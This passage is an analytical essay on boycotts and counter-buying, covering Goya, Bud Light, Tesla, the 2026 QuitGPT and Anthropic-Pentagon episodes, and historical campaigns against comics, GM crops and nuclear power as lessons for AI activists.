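A boycott asks people not to buy a product that is still on sale, so anyone who dislikes the boycotters can easily respond by buying it. Buying a product to support it against a boycott or an attack is called counter-buying, or a buycott. Even a famous product can gain from this, as Dr. Seuss books may have in March 2021.

Adoption in this section means buying a brand of food, beer or car, paying for a music service, or installing and using a chatbot.

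Once people treat a purchase as a sign of political loyalty, opponents avoid the product and supporters buy it. But opponents can only stop buying something they used to buy, and supporters add most if they were not customers already:

**change in customers = (non-customers × share who start) − (customers × share who stop)**

Suppose 70 of a town's 1,000 households buy a brand, and a boycott persuades a tenth of them to stop. The brand loses seven households and can replace them by winning fewer than 1% of the other 930. If 600 households bought the brand, it would lose 60 and have to win 15% of the remaining 400. Counter-buying therefore favours small brands, much as publicity favours obscure ones. However, the formula ignores how much each customer buys, and a household that buys one can of beans to oppose a boycott does not replace one that buys beans every week.

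### Goya's two good weeks

In July 2020 Robert Unanue, the chief executive of the Latin food company Goya, praised President Trump at the White House. Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded with a #BuyGoya campaign. The boycott got nearly all the attention. More than 1,500 news stories had Goya in the headline, and only 18 mentioned the counter-buying, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023). Unanue claimed that sales had risen by 1,000%.

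Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2022), in *Frontiers: Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, used the shopping records of 33,486 households that bought Goya products in 2019 or 2020. After adjusting for prices, holidays, the time of year and the pandemic, they estimated that sales rose by 22% for two weeks. The gain disappeared within three weeks. In total, it equaled about three ordinary days of sales, or less than 1% of annual sales.

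In heavily Republican counties the increase was 56.4%. Nearly 17% of the people who bought Goya products in those two weeks were first-time buyers, and they came disproportionately from Republican areas. The researchers found no strong boycott effect in heavily Democratic counties or among Latino customers. This is surprising because, of 300 leading grocery brands, Goya was the most dependent on left-leaning counties. Anna Tuchman told Kellogg Insight that loyalty protected the company, especially for products with no close equivalent, such as its Adobo seasoning. Few people could boycott Goya anyway, since only 7% of American households bought its products regularly.

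The attack on Goya brought in new customers who did not stay, but it is unclear whether they bought to support Trump or because they had just heard of the brand. In *Rejoinder*, a reply to critics, Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2023) accept that the news coverage may have worked as advertising, and may have worked better in Republican counties if fewer people there knew the brand. They still think politics mattered, because people who discover a product through advertising should keep buying it for longer, whereas people who buy to make a point can stop once they have made it. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since some people may have tried an unfamiliar brand once and gone back to their usual beans.

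Liaukonytė and colleagues then studied Spotify. In January 2022 the singer Neil Young demanded that the streaming service remove his music because it would not restrict COVID-19 misinformation on Joe Rogan's podcast. Calls to cancel subscriptions spread on Twitter, and Spotify's share price fell by 12%. Using card payments from a panel of 1.56 million Americans, the researchers found that the number of paying subscribers kept growing at its earlier rate for the next eight weeks. They found no organised counter-buying on Twitter that could have hidden a loss of subscribers. Many subscribers probably stayed because leaving meant losing their playlists. Free listeners could leave more easily, but the data did not cover them.

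Twitter users stopped discussing each boycott within two weeks. Studies of chief executives who spoke out for gun control found effects on their companies' customers that lasted up to eight or ten weeks.

### Bud Light's lasting losses

In April 2023 Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, promoted Bud Light in a sponsored social media post, and conservatives called for a boycott. In *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later*, Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2024) tracked the purchases of 150,000 households. Sales were 28% lower over the next three months than in the same months of earlier years, and 32% lower in the last quarter of 2023. Sales initially fell by 32% in more Republican counties and 22% in more Democratic ones, so left-leaning drinkers were clearly not making up the loss. The company had given them little reason to, because it had put the managers responsible for the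 campaign on leave, which also kept the story in the news.

Light beer is easy to replace. About 15% of the frequent beer drinkers who had preferred Bud Light moved most of their spending to other brands, mainly Coors, Miller and Yuengling. People also drink beer in front of their friends, and social drinkers were more likely to give up Bud Light than those who mostly drank in private.

As sales fell, shops gave Bud Light less shelf space and bars gave it fewer taps, so people with no opinion about the boycott came across the beer less often. Liaukonytė and colleagues think this is why the drop in sales in Democratic counties grew over the year and became closer to the drop in Republican ones. In the adoption formula, lower willingness had reduced access, and shops do not automatically restore a brand's shelf space when its critics calm down.

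Bud Light's critics calmed down, but its sales kept falling. NOTUS's *How Bud Light Won Back MAGA* reports that Bud Light adverts surrounded the cage at a martial-arts event on the White House lawn in June 2026, held for Trump's 80th birthday. Bud Light had slipped to third place among American retail beers by July 2024, according to WSVN's *Bud Light loses more ground slipping to No 3 in America*. Ryan (2026) reports in *AB InBev shifts Bud Light marketing as U.S. sales decline continues* that an analyst expected it to sell 12.7 million barrels in 2026, down from 15.8 million in 2024.

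The boycott cannot explain the whole decline. Bud Light sold 41 million barrels a year at its peak in 2007 and 2008. Without a 32% loss, it would still have sold only about 23 million in 2024, so most of the fall from the peak must have had other causes. Americans have been drinking less beer, and the brand's owner has cut its advertising. Bud Light's sales were probably falling before the boycott, so comparing them with earlier years may somewhat overstate the boycott's effect.

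### Tesla and Elon Musk's politics

In early 2025 demonstrators gathered outside Tesla showrooms to protest against Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, who was working for the Trump administration. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025), the main estimate of Tesla's lost sales, measures how Musk's politics affected American sales from October 2022, when he completed his purchase of Twitter, to April 2025. The protests may have added to the losses, but they began too late to have caused those of the first two years.

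Gillingham and colleagues compared new car registrations in counties with different shares of Democratic voters. Before Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, Tesla sales had been growing faster in the more Democratic counties, and afterwards the pattern reversed. An ordinary difference-in-differences comparison would have given the wrong answer, because sales in the counties had not been moving in parallel before the purchase. The researchers therefore used two other methods. One assumed that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line and measured how far sales fell short of it. The other tracked the gap between sales of Teslas and of other electric and hybrid cars, because that gap had differed between more and less Democratic counties by a steady amount before the purchase.

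The two methods give estimates of 1 million and 1.26 million lost sales, or 40% to 45% of the cars Tesla would have sold without Musk's politics.

Industry analysts doubted that the effect was so large, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025). The estimate implies that, without the effect, Tesla would have been selling two and a half times as many cars by the first quarter of 2025, despite its ageing models and growing competition. Gillingham and colleagues also had to assume that Musk's politics did not lead Republicans to buy more Teslas. Surveys support this assumption, and sales in heavily Republican counties showed no unusual rise. Any counter-buying there would still make the true loss smaller.

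Few conservatives bought Teslas to support the company, even though 75% of Republicans viewed Musk positively in a March 2025 poll, because most Republicans did not want an electric car. Psychological research suggests that people reject a product over one thing they dislike more readily than they adopt it for one thing they like. Showing support by buying a car also costs much more than doing so by buying beans.

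Musk endorsed the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland in December 2024, which gave researchers a clearer event to study. Buggle, Butschek and Tenschert (2026), in *Political Identity and Consumer Behaviour*, found that Tesla sales then rose by up to 30% in right-leaning German districts relative to left-leaning ones. Despite this relative gain, total sales fell, and the researchers estimated that Tesla lost about 13,000 sales in the first half of 2025, or 6,500 on their most cautious assumptions.

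Tesla owners behaved differently from people shopping for a new car. Private listings of used Teslas did not change more in left-leaning districts than in right-leaning ones. An owner who sells early loses money and has to find another car, while a shopper can choose a different make.

### Why some boycotts last

| Product | Switching for existing customers | Who sees it being used | Change in sales |
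|---|---|---|---|
| Goya, 2020 | Easy for beans, harder for its own seasonings | Mostly the household | Up 22% for two weeks, then back to normal |
| Spotify, 2022 | Possible, but they lose their playlists | Mostly the listener | No change in paying subscribers over eight weeks |
| Bud Light, 2023 | Very easy | Friends and other drinkers | Down 28% in three months and 32% by the end of the year |
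| Tesla in the United States, 2022–2025 | Expensive for owners, easy for people choosing a new car | Everyone on the road | 40% to 45% below the estimate without Musk's politics |

Boycotts did lasting damage where customers had good alternatives and other people could see what they chose. Bud Light and Tesla also stayed in the news much longer than Goya. With only four cases, we cannot tell which of these differences mattered most.

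All four are also famous, so they have the same selection bias that makes celebrated backfires misleading. University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* reports that positive and negative reactions often cancelled out in a large sample of consumer protests. Wang, the study's author, advises companies to wait a few months for shoppers to return to their habits, but treats the Bud Light boycott as an exception. So a typical boycott probably neither ruins its target nor gives it many new customers.

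Many boycotters keep using the same technology. Customers who left Bud Light kept drinking beer. In the United States, Gillingham and colleagues estimated that other electric and hybrid cars gained 98 sales for every 100 that Tesla lost. In Germany, Buggle and colleagues found no measurable switch to other electric cars, so some buyers there may have delayed buying or bought something else.

### From QuitGPT to the Pentagon dispute

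In early 2026, people's choice of chatbot became a way to show their politics. A campaign called QuitGPT began urging people to give up ChatGPT, and a few weeks later a dispute between the American government and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gave them another reason to take sides.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. The negotiations failed, and in late February 2026 the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude. On 28 February, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

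The research firm Sensor Tower estimated what people in the United States did with the two apps that weekend. The table gives the day-over-day changes that Lee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*.

| United States | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | not given |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |
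| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | not given | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT uninstalls | not given | +295% | not given |

Claude reached first place in Apple's American App Store on the Saturday and was still there three days later. Its downloads had roughly doubled in two days. Appfigures, another tracking firm, estimated a rise of 88% on the Saturday alone, according to *ChatGPT uninstalls surged by 295% after DoD deal* (2026). Appfigures also found that Claude passed ChatGPT in daily American downloads for the first time that day, while Sensor Tower dates the change to 2 March.

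The order of events helps to separate the possible causes. Claude's downloads jumped on the Friday, before OpenAI announced its deal, so the people who downloaded it then were not reacting to the deal. They may have admired Anthropic's refusal, wanted to defy the government or simply heard of Claude for the first time. The surge in ChatGPT uninstalls is much easier to explain as anger at OpenAI, since it came on the Saturday, along with a 775% rise in one-star reviews. Downloads of Google's chatbot Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose by 9%, compared with an average of 2% a day over the previous month. Growing interest in chatbots generally can therefore explain only a small part of Claude's gain.

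### How many people left ChatGPT

The 295% increase means that uninstalls were nearly four times as high as the day before. Like Uber's 850%, the figure was reported without the starting number. It also compares uninstalls with only a single day, and they seem to have varied a lot from day to day. Lee reports that they rose by an average of 9% a day over the previous 30 days. A steady 9% daily rise would have increased them 13-fold in a month, so the average must combine large rises with large falls.

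An average over several days gives a steadier comparison. From 28 February to 3 March, ChatGPT's daily uninstalls averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days. In those four days, it had as many uninstalls as in 12 ordinary days, which is eight days' worth more than usual.

The effect on use was much smaller. By Sunday, ChatGPT had 17% fewer daily users in the United States than on Friday, but only 2% fewer than a week earlier. Most of the weekend fall was probably the usual drop when people are away from work and school. ChatGPT's downloads also fell on Saturday, mainly because they had jumped on Friday, and ended the day within 1% of Thursday's level.

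Visits to ChatGPT's American website were down 17% on the Sunday compared with 23 February, the date Lee gives. That looks more serious, but 23 February was a Monday, so if that date is right, some of the fall would also be due to the weekend.

Claude could grow quickly without taking many users from ChatGPT, because ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large. Claude's daily users in the United States rose by about 27% over the three days. If the 60-to-1 ratio also held in the United States, that gain equalled less than half of one per cent of ChatGPT's users there.

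In early March, Claude was gaining more than a million sign-ups a day, while ChatGPT had roughly 900 million weekly users. A month at that rate would bring Claude about 30 million new accounts. Even if every one belonged to someone who had left ChatGPT, that would be about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and most people who signed up for Claude could easily have kept using ChatGPT as well.

Sign-ups also exaggerate regular use. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash* reports that ChatGPT had 250.5 million daily mobile users worldwide. At the same 60-to-1 ratio, Claude would have a little over four million. Lee reports that Claude's worldwide daily users rose by 10% on 2 March, which would be about 400,000 people. If sign-ups had already reached a million a day by then, fewer than half became additional daily users of the app. Others may have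 used Claude on a computer, or only occasionally.

QuitGPT's organisers counted pledges, which are weaker evidence than any of these figures. Somebody can pledge to leave ChatGPT without having an account, cancel a subscription but keep using the free version, or leave for a week and come back. Even if a million people kept their pledges, they would make up only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The boycott could matter more to OpenAI if most of those who left were paying customers, because a small share of users provides the subscription income. To find out, we would need to compare subscription cancellations during the boycott with the usual number.

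The effect of the QuitGPT campaign itself is even harder to measure. The campaign had been asking people to leave ChatGPT for weeks before the Pentagon deal, but uninstalls surged on the day of the deal. It may have given angry users a ready-made reason and instructions for leaving, or they may have deleted the app without having heard of QuitGPT.

### Whether the attack on Claude backfired

The government's order against Claude appears to have backfired, as Claude rose to first place in the App Store, but part of that growth would have happened anyway. Claude climbed from 124th on 28 January to the low twenties by 22 February, before the order, so a comparison between late January and early March would overstate the order's effect. The earlier climb does not mean that most of the growth came before the order, because moving from the low twenties to first place takes far more downloads than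 moving from 124th to the low twenties. News about the negotiations may also have contributed to the earlier climb.

ContentGrip reports that Claude's web traffic grew by 43% in a month and nearly 300% in a year, which averages about 12% a month. The dispute probably helped push traffic above its trend, but it was already growing quickly.

The government's order applied only to federal agencies, and the Pentagon's restrictions apply only to the military and to contractors' work for it, so the government was not trying to stop the public from using Claude. Consumer downloads are a side effect and do not show whether the order achieved its purpose. For Anthropic, the new customers could offset the loss of government work. At $20 a month, about 830,000 subscribers paying for a year would bring in as much as the $200 million contract. Subscription revenue from Claude's app in the United States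 rose by 28% on the Friday and 25% on the Saturday, but most people who download a chatbot do not pay for it.

Claude's surge is better evidence about counter-buying in a political quarrel than about whether a warning about AI can increase demand. The government is far more powerful than Anthropic, so its order could provoke the kind of anger that censorship does, whereas groups that warn about AI are usually the weaker side. The dispute also publicised Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance, which many users liked, while a campaign that calls a chatbot unsafe publicises a fault.

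QuitGPT is closer to an ordinary opposition campaign, and it did not backfire. ChatGPT lost a small share of its American users that weekend, and there was no sign that supporters rushed to download it. It was already so widely used that it had little to gain from counter-buying. In the formula at the start of this section, ChatGPT resembles the brand that most households already buy, and Claude resembles Goya.

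However, switching from ChatGPT to Claude does not reduce the use of AI. Claude had recently added a feature for importing saved information from another chatbot, which made switching easier and gave people less reason to give up chatbots altogether. Total adoption may even have risen, if some people who had never used a chatbot installed Claude to support Anthropic. The app data do not show whether this happened, because someone who installs Claude might be replacing ChatGPT, adding a second chatbot or trying one for the first time. A survey of what new users had used before could tell these groups apart. A campaign against AI as a whole would ask its supporters to give up much more, because it could not offer them another chatbot.

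### After the first week

Lee's figures end on 3 March, three days after OpenAI announced its deal. Judging only by the news, Goya's gain was still growing or near its peak at the same stage, but it was gone within three weeks. Claude was more likely to keep its new users, because people who start using a chatbot may find it useful every day, whereas people who bought Goya beans could return to their usual brand without losing anything.

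To measure how much of the surge lasted, researchers could compare people who joined Claude that weekend with people who had joined a month earlier, and check what share of each group still used it after six months. Claude's total users or revenue later in 2026 would not be enough, because both could have grown through better models or sales to businesses even if everyone who joined during the dispute had left.

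Seven months after Claude reached first place in the App Store, the Pentagon still had a court's approval to keep it out of military work. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate legal powers, and the company challenged both designations. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, Press Rundown reports. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to treat the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national-security risk. Anthropic disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

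## How campaigns have reduced adoption

The government's order brought Claude new customers but also kept it out of military work. An opposition campaign can likewise make more people aware of a technology while reducing the number who use it. In the adoption formula, this happens when willingness and access together fall by more than awareness rises. In this section, adoption means buying comic books, planting genetically modified (GM) crops or generating electricity from nuclear power.

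Shops and suppliers can refuse to handle a product, which keeps it from all their customers, including those who disagree with the campaign. Regulators can restrict a product by law. Campaigners who can't get it banned may still delay it, which raises its cost and may lead investors to put their money elsewhere. Finally, using the product can become shameful, as smoking has in many places. Only this last route depends on changing many users' minds, while the others depend on gatekeepers, the people and organisations that can stop a product from reaching its users.

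### American comic books in 1954

Kidman (2015) reports in *Self-Regulation through Distribution* that more than 70 million Americans read comic books in the early 1950s. Monthly sales fell from 80 million copies to 40 million between 1954 and 1955, and more than half of the publishers had closed by 1956. The usual explanation is a campaign against comics, whose best-known leader was Fredric Wertham, a psychiatrist who blamed them for juvenile delinquency.

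Wertham's evidence was poor. He said that all the delinquent children he had studied read comics, but so did about nine in ten American children. Professor Frederic Thrasher objected in 1949 that Wertham relied on a selected group of extreme cases. The public was still convinced, and in a Gallup poll published in November 1954, 70% of respondents thought comics deserved some of the blame for teenage crime.

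Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent* in 1954, and a Senate subcommittee held televised hearings on comics that April and June. The hearings gave comics a great deal of publicity, but mainly informed adults, since children already knew about comics. *"Operation Clean-Up" and After* (2013), a history of the campaign, describes the hearings as many people's introduction to what their children were reading. The senators rejected government censorship but warned in their report, excerpted in History Matters' *Violent Death in Every Form Imaginable*, that if the industry failed to regulate itself, "other ways and means must—and will—be found" to protect children.

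Publishers reached newsstands through only 13 national distributors and the wholesalers they supplied. William Gaines, whose company EC specialised in horror comics, had testified at the hearings, and many wholesalers refused to carry his comics. Gaines called a meeting of publishers to organise a defence. The nine who came first voted to ban the words "crime", "horror" and "terror" from titles, and he walked out. In October 1954 a new trade association adopted a code with 41 provisions. Its reviewers checked comics before publication, and those they approved carried a seal on the cover. In the first months they rejected 126 stories and had 5,656 panels replaced.

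Publishers had tried a similar code in 1948, but only a third of them signed up and it soon collapsed. This time distributors made the code effective. Gaines cancelled his horror and crime comics and stayed out of the association, but distributors would not take his new comics without the seal. He joined, but his comics still could not get onto newsstands, and he gave up comic books about ten months later. Dell, the largest publisher, also refused to join, but it published no crime or horror and had no comparable trouble with distributors. Distributors seem to have been avoiding publishers with a bad reputation more than enforcing the seal.

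By July 1955, New York and 12 other states had banned crime, horror or sex comics or restricted their sale to adults. Several states also outlawed tie-in sales, in which a distributor made newsdealers take unwanted comics to get popular magazines, as Moore recounts in *Illustrated, Incitive, and Indecent*. These laws gave shopkeepers more power to refuse a comic. But most states acted in 1955, when sales were already falling, so the laws cannot have started the decline.

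The loss of crime and horror comics could explain at most about half of the decline in sales. According to the Library of Congress (2022), these genres made up about a quarter of all comics, or 20 million copies a month. Even if the campaign had eliminated them all, and their readers had bought nothing else, sales would have fallen only from 80 million to 60 million. The other 20 million lost sales must have come from damage to the reputation of comics in general, or from something else.

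Television is the obvious alternative explanation for the collapse of comics. The share of American homes with a set rose from 9% in 1950 to 64.5% in 1955, according to TVB's *National Television Penetration Trends* (2022). The Kirby Museum's *The Real Reason for the Decline of Comics* argues that television spread too gradually to explain such a sudden collapse, citing romance comics, which 23 companies published in June 1954 and only seven in February 1957. This argument isn't conclusive, because a slow loss of readers can cause many closures at once when publishers start losing money.

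The museum blames Wertham and the hearings, and dates the first fall in the number of romance titles to May 1954, just after the hearings opened on 21 April. But it also says that printing and distribution took about two months, so publishers had probably dropped the titles missing in May before the hearings began. Earlier campaigning against comics could still have influenced them.

Publishers had also been printing too many comics. In *Visualizing Comic Book Circulation Narratives*, Plencner cites an estimate that the industry peaked in 1952 at about a billion copies, and shows that Marvel flooded newsstands that year with seven issues of each of seven titles in six months. Kidman suggests that market problems may have helped cause the censorship, rather than the other way round. In her account, the code stabilised the business because it let the big publishers, who controlled distribution,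 push out the small ones.

The records are too unreliable to show how much the campaign contributed to the wider collapse in comics. Kidman reports that two thirds of some 600 titles had disappeared by 1956, while *"Operation Clean-Up" and After* counts 364 titles in July 1954 and 293 in May 1956, a fall of only a fifth. The campaign very probably drove horror comics off the newsstands, which was its main aim, and it probably contributed to the wider collapse too. Some readers presumably watched television instead, and Gaines moved into magazines.

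### GM crops in Europe

Many GM crops contain genes that help them resist insects or survive weedkillers. These traits are useful to farmers, but European shoppers could expect slightly cheaper food at most. The crops reached Europe in March 1996, during the mad cow disease scare. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

Environmental groups pressured supermarkets to drop GM ingredients through leaflets and media campaigns. The British chain Iceland did so in March 1998, and other large European supermarkets followed by the spring of 1999. Shoppers who did not care about the issue or had never heard of it stopped buying GM food because the shops no longer sold it. Supermarkets had little reason to resist, since they could buy ordinary soya and maize instead and few customers would notice the difference.

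Schurman and Munro conclude in *Targeting capital* that the British movement against GM food effectively closed the country's market to it, while a similar American movement had a negligible impact. In *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, Schurman argues that the industry's structure was a primary reason for the European movement's success. The Sentience Institute concludes more generally, from its own study of GM food, that campaigns affect a technology more easily when buyers in the supply chain have more power over sellers than sellers have over them.

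European governments also blocked GM crops. From 1997 several countries banned crops that the European Union had approved, and in June 1999 five of them refused to accept any new ones. The EU approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, though Charlie Harrison, who has studied past protests as a guide for AI activists, dates the pause more narrowly to 1999 to 2002. He also notes that Green parties sympathetic to the campaigners belonged to the governing coalitions in France and Germany. American campaigners faced a federal regulator that was less responsive to public opinion.

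Activists made research more expensive by destroying crops in experimental fields. Extra security for one British wheat trial cost £180,000. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, although companies also had less reason to test crops they could not sell.

Protest could also affect investment from inside a company. In *From Streets to Suites*, Weber, Rao and Thomas studied how German drug companies responded to an earlier movement against biotechnology. The protests weakened the technology's supporters within the companies, divided senior managers and made investment seem more uncertain. Some companies shifted investment away from biotechnology projects in Germany.

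The difference in planting is still enormous. The table combines 2024 figures from Seed World's *Adoption Record* (2025) and AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* (2025) with Harrison's slightly older figure for Europe.

| Place | GM crops, millions of hectares |
|---|---|
| World | 209.8 |
| United States | 75.4 |
| Brazil | 67.9 |
| Argentina | 23.8 |
| Europe | about 0.1 |

Spain has about 95% of the EU's GM crop area, and farmers there can legally grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize (Guerrero, 2025, *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual 2025*).

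Mad cow disease, though unrelated to genetic engineering, made Europeans less willing to trust assurances about food, so opposition might have grown without a campaign. But shoppers' worry alone does not make every supermarket remove the same ingredient within about a year. The campaigners gave shops and governments a specific demand, and the halt probably would not have lasted so long without the campaign.

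*Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* attributed the success of Europe's campaign against GM crops to "peculiar circumstances" and predicted in 2007 that changes in world farming would make it harder to repeat. Restrictions on planting have lasted for many years since. The campaign kept GM crops out of European fields and GM food off most shelves, but GM crops are still imported for animal feed, which shoppers rarely think about. Guerrero reports that Spain is a major user of GM feed, so many Europeans who would refuse a GM tomato eat meat from animals raised on GM crops.

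The European campaign against GM crops did not stop them from spreading elsewhere. The United States, Brazil and Argentina have about four fifths of the world's GM crop area, and Ghana recently began growing GM cowpeas, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. Farmers in the Americas would probably have adopted the crops whatever Europe did, so the campaign did not push this cultivation abroad.

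### Nuclear power

A nuclear power station is expensive to build and cheap to run, so its owner has to borrow heavily long before there is any electricity to sell. This makes delay a powerful weapon. If a company borrows the whole cost at the start and repays nothing until the plant opens,

**debt at opening = amount borrowed × (1 + interest rate)^years of construction**

The table applies this to an invented plant that costs $1 billion.

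| Interest rate | Debt after 5 years | Debt after 10 years | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $1.22 billion | $1.48 billion | $0.26 billion |
| 10% | $1.61 billion | $2.59 billion | $0.98 billion |

Companies borrow in stages, so they owe less interest than in this example. But the example shows why it is so hard to settle whether protesters or interest rates ruined nuclear power. The five-year delay costs almost four times as much at 10% interest as at 4%, and removing either the delay or the high rate would eliminate most of that extra cost.

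In 1977 police arrested 1,414 people who had occupied the construction site of the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire. Lawsuits and disputes over permits went on for years. The plant's main owner went bankrupt in 1988, and the plant opened in 1990 with one reactor instead of the planned two.

The Shoreham plant on Long Island, which cost about $6 billion, never operated commercially. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American regulators required evacuation plans for the area around each plant. The county government refused to take part in Shoreham's plan, and the owner eventually agreed to sell the finished plant to New York State for a dollar. The protesters could not have closed Shoreham by themselves, but the requirement that followed the accident gave sympathetic local officials a near-veto. Opponents of AI data centres now try to use local permits in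 a similar way.

American utilities had started cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast. Short-term interest rates approached 20% in the early 1980s. The industry would therefore have shrunk even without protests. The campaign probably contributed most to the decline at plants such as Seabrook and Shoreham, where construction had begun and every year of delay was expensive.

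In West Germany, local farmers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975, and the reactor was never built. The anti-nuclear movement also helped create the Green party, which entered the national government in 1998 and agreed with the Social Democrats to phase out nuclear power slowly. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. Harrison reports that the extension was worth about €73 billion in extra profits to the energy companies.

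A few months later, an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima disaster in Japan. Huge crowds demonstrated in Germany, and the Greens threatened Merkel's party in state elections. Merkel reversed course, and parliament voted overwhelmingly to phase out nuclear power. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, even though energy prices had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Swedish energy company Vattenfall sought €4.7 billion in compensation.

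France still gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, although people there knew about the same accidents and also protested. A demonstrator died at the site of the Creys-Malville reactor in 1977, and in 1981 President François Mitterrand cancelled a plant at Plogoff in Brittany after fierce local resistance. But a state-owned utility built the French reactors with the support of the central government and most large parties, so local opponents had few officials to win over.

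The comparison with France suggests that Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima cannot explain Germany's exit on their own. It doesn't show how much the protests contributed, because Germany also had plenty of coal to burn instead, while France had very little. Most plausibly, decades of campaigning had built a party and public support for an exit before the Fukushima disaster. Without them, Merkel might have ordered safety checks and kept the reactors running.

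Closing Germany's reactors did not reduce demand for electricity. Wind and solar power replaced much of the nuclear output, but coal and gas plants also ran more than they would have otherwise, and Germany still imports some nuclear electricity from France. Italy also imports nuclear electricity. It had its own reactors and closed them after a referendum in 1987, although Harrison lists it among countries that never introduced nuclear power. Much of the world's reactor building has moved to China.

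### Harrison's lessons for AI activists

Harrison wrote two studies in 2023, when groups such as PauseAI were holding the first protests against the risks of advanced AI. He was replying to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had argued in his book *The Coming Wave* that technologies such as electricity always spread eventually. Harrison thinks electricity is the wrong comparison, because individual tinkerers developed it, while a handful of rich companies are building frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. So he looked for technologies with similar commercial or strategic backing that people had nevertheless restrained. He also argues that even if a technology spreads eventually, a short delay could matter a lot.

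For each case he estimated how much protests had raised the probability of the outcome:

**effect of protests = probability with protests − probability without them**

| Outcome | Estimated effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stronger British climate policies in 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment related to cooling the planet | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt in GM approvals | 30–50 |
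| Germany's nuclear exit | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan's decision to give up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden's decision not to build them | 1–15 |

A reader pointed out an error in Harrison's original formula, which subtracted the outcome's probability without protests from 100%. That treats an outcome as certain because it happened. If the halt in GM approvals had a 50% chance without protests and a 70% chance with them, the protests raised the probability by 20 percentage points, but the original formula would give 50 points. Harrison accepted the correction and revised the text.

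The corrected formula is right, but nobody can observe either probability, so the figures are informed guesses. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on GM crops and surveyed six historians, but spent only two to five hours on each of the other cases. He discloses that he has taken part in AI protests.

Harrison draws his practical advice mainly from the GM campaign. That campaign faced powerful companies and, unlike the campaign against nuclear power, had no disaster to point to. Small demonstrations attracted plenty of coverage. News of mad cow disease and of Dolly the cloned sheep mobilised people instead, though neither involved GM crops. Harrison thinks activists should build organisations before such events, form broad coalitions and talk about injustice more than about probabilities of catastrophe. GM campaigners could cast the seed company Monsanto as a villain, whereas AI protesters tended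 to blame an arms race or capitalism.

One reader objected that none of the other industries could spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that governments considered those technologies less important to national competitiveness than AI. Harrison replied that fossil-fuel, biotechnology and nuclear companies had also had huge sums at stake, and that an industry's actual spending on lobbying is what matters. This reply was reasonable in 2023, when investors valued OpenAI at about $30 billion, but it is weaker now that AI companies are much larger. Harrison agreed that AI is strategically more important than his other cases, and he saw the lack of political allies for a pause as the main obstacle.

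Another reader noted that societies restricted GM crops, CFCs and nuclear weapons after people had begun to use them, but that it might be too late to restrain artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, once it exists. That would make SCoPEx the closest match, since campaigners stopped the experiment before it took place. But its organisers were university researchers who gave way about a month after an open letter from the Indigenous Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups, and a company that has spent billions of dollars on computers is unlikely to give up so easily.

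Some readers also objected that the GM protesters were wrong. Harrison agrees that Europe overregulated GM crops, but he was asking only whether the protests worked. The objection still matters to activists, because the same campaign methods can stop useful technologies as well as harmful ones.

Selection bias can make protest look less effective than it is. Famous backfires get attention, but after a campaign succeeds, people may decide that the technology was never going to work, and so forget the campaign. Harrison's list has the opposite bias, because he looked for cases in which a society had refused a technology.

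### Conditions for success

In all three campaigns, a few gatekeepers could keep the product from most of its users. They were comics distributors, European supermarkets and governments, and officials who could close a reactor. The evidence that this mattered is fairly good, because each case offers a comparison. The comics code failed in 1948 but worked in 1954, when distributors supported it. Similar campaigns against GM food succeeded in Britain, where supermarkets gave in, and failed in the United States. German opponents of nuclear power found allies in government that French opponents lacked.

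The gatekeepers were also able to say no because they had substitutes. Newsstands could sell other magazines, supermarkets could buy ordinary soya, and electricity companies could burn coal. Substitutes also helped the campaign against CFCs. Harrison writes that DuPont, a leading producer, supported an international treaty to limit CFCs once it saw that it could profit from the replacements. He sees no obvious substitute for frontier AI models.

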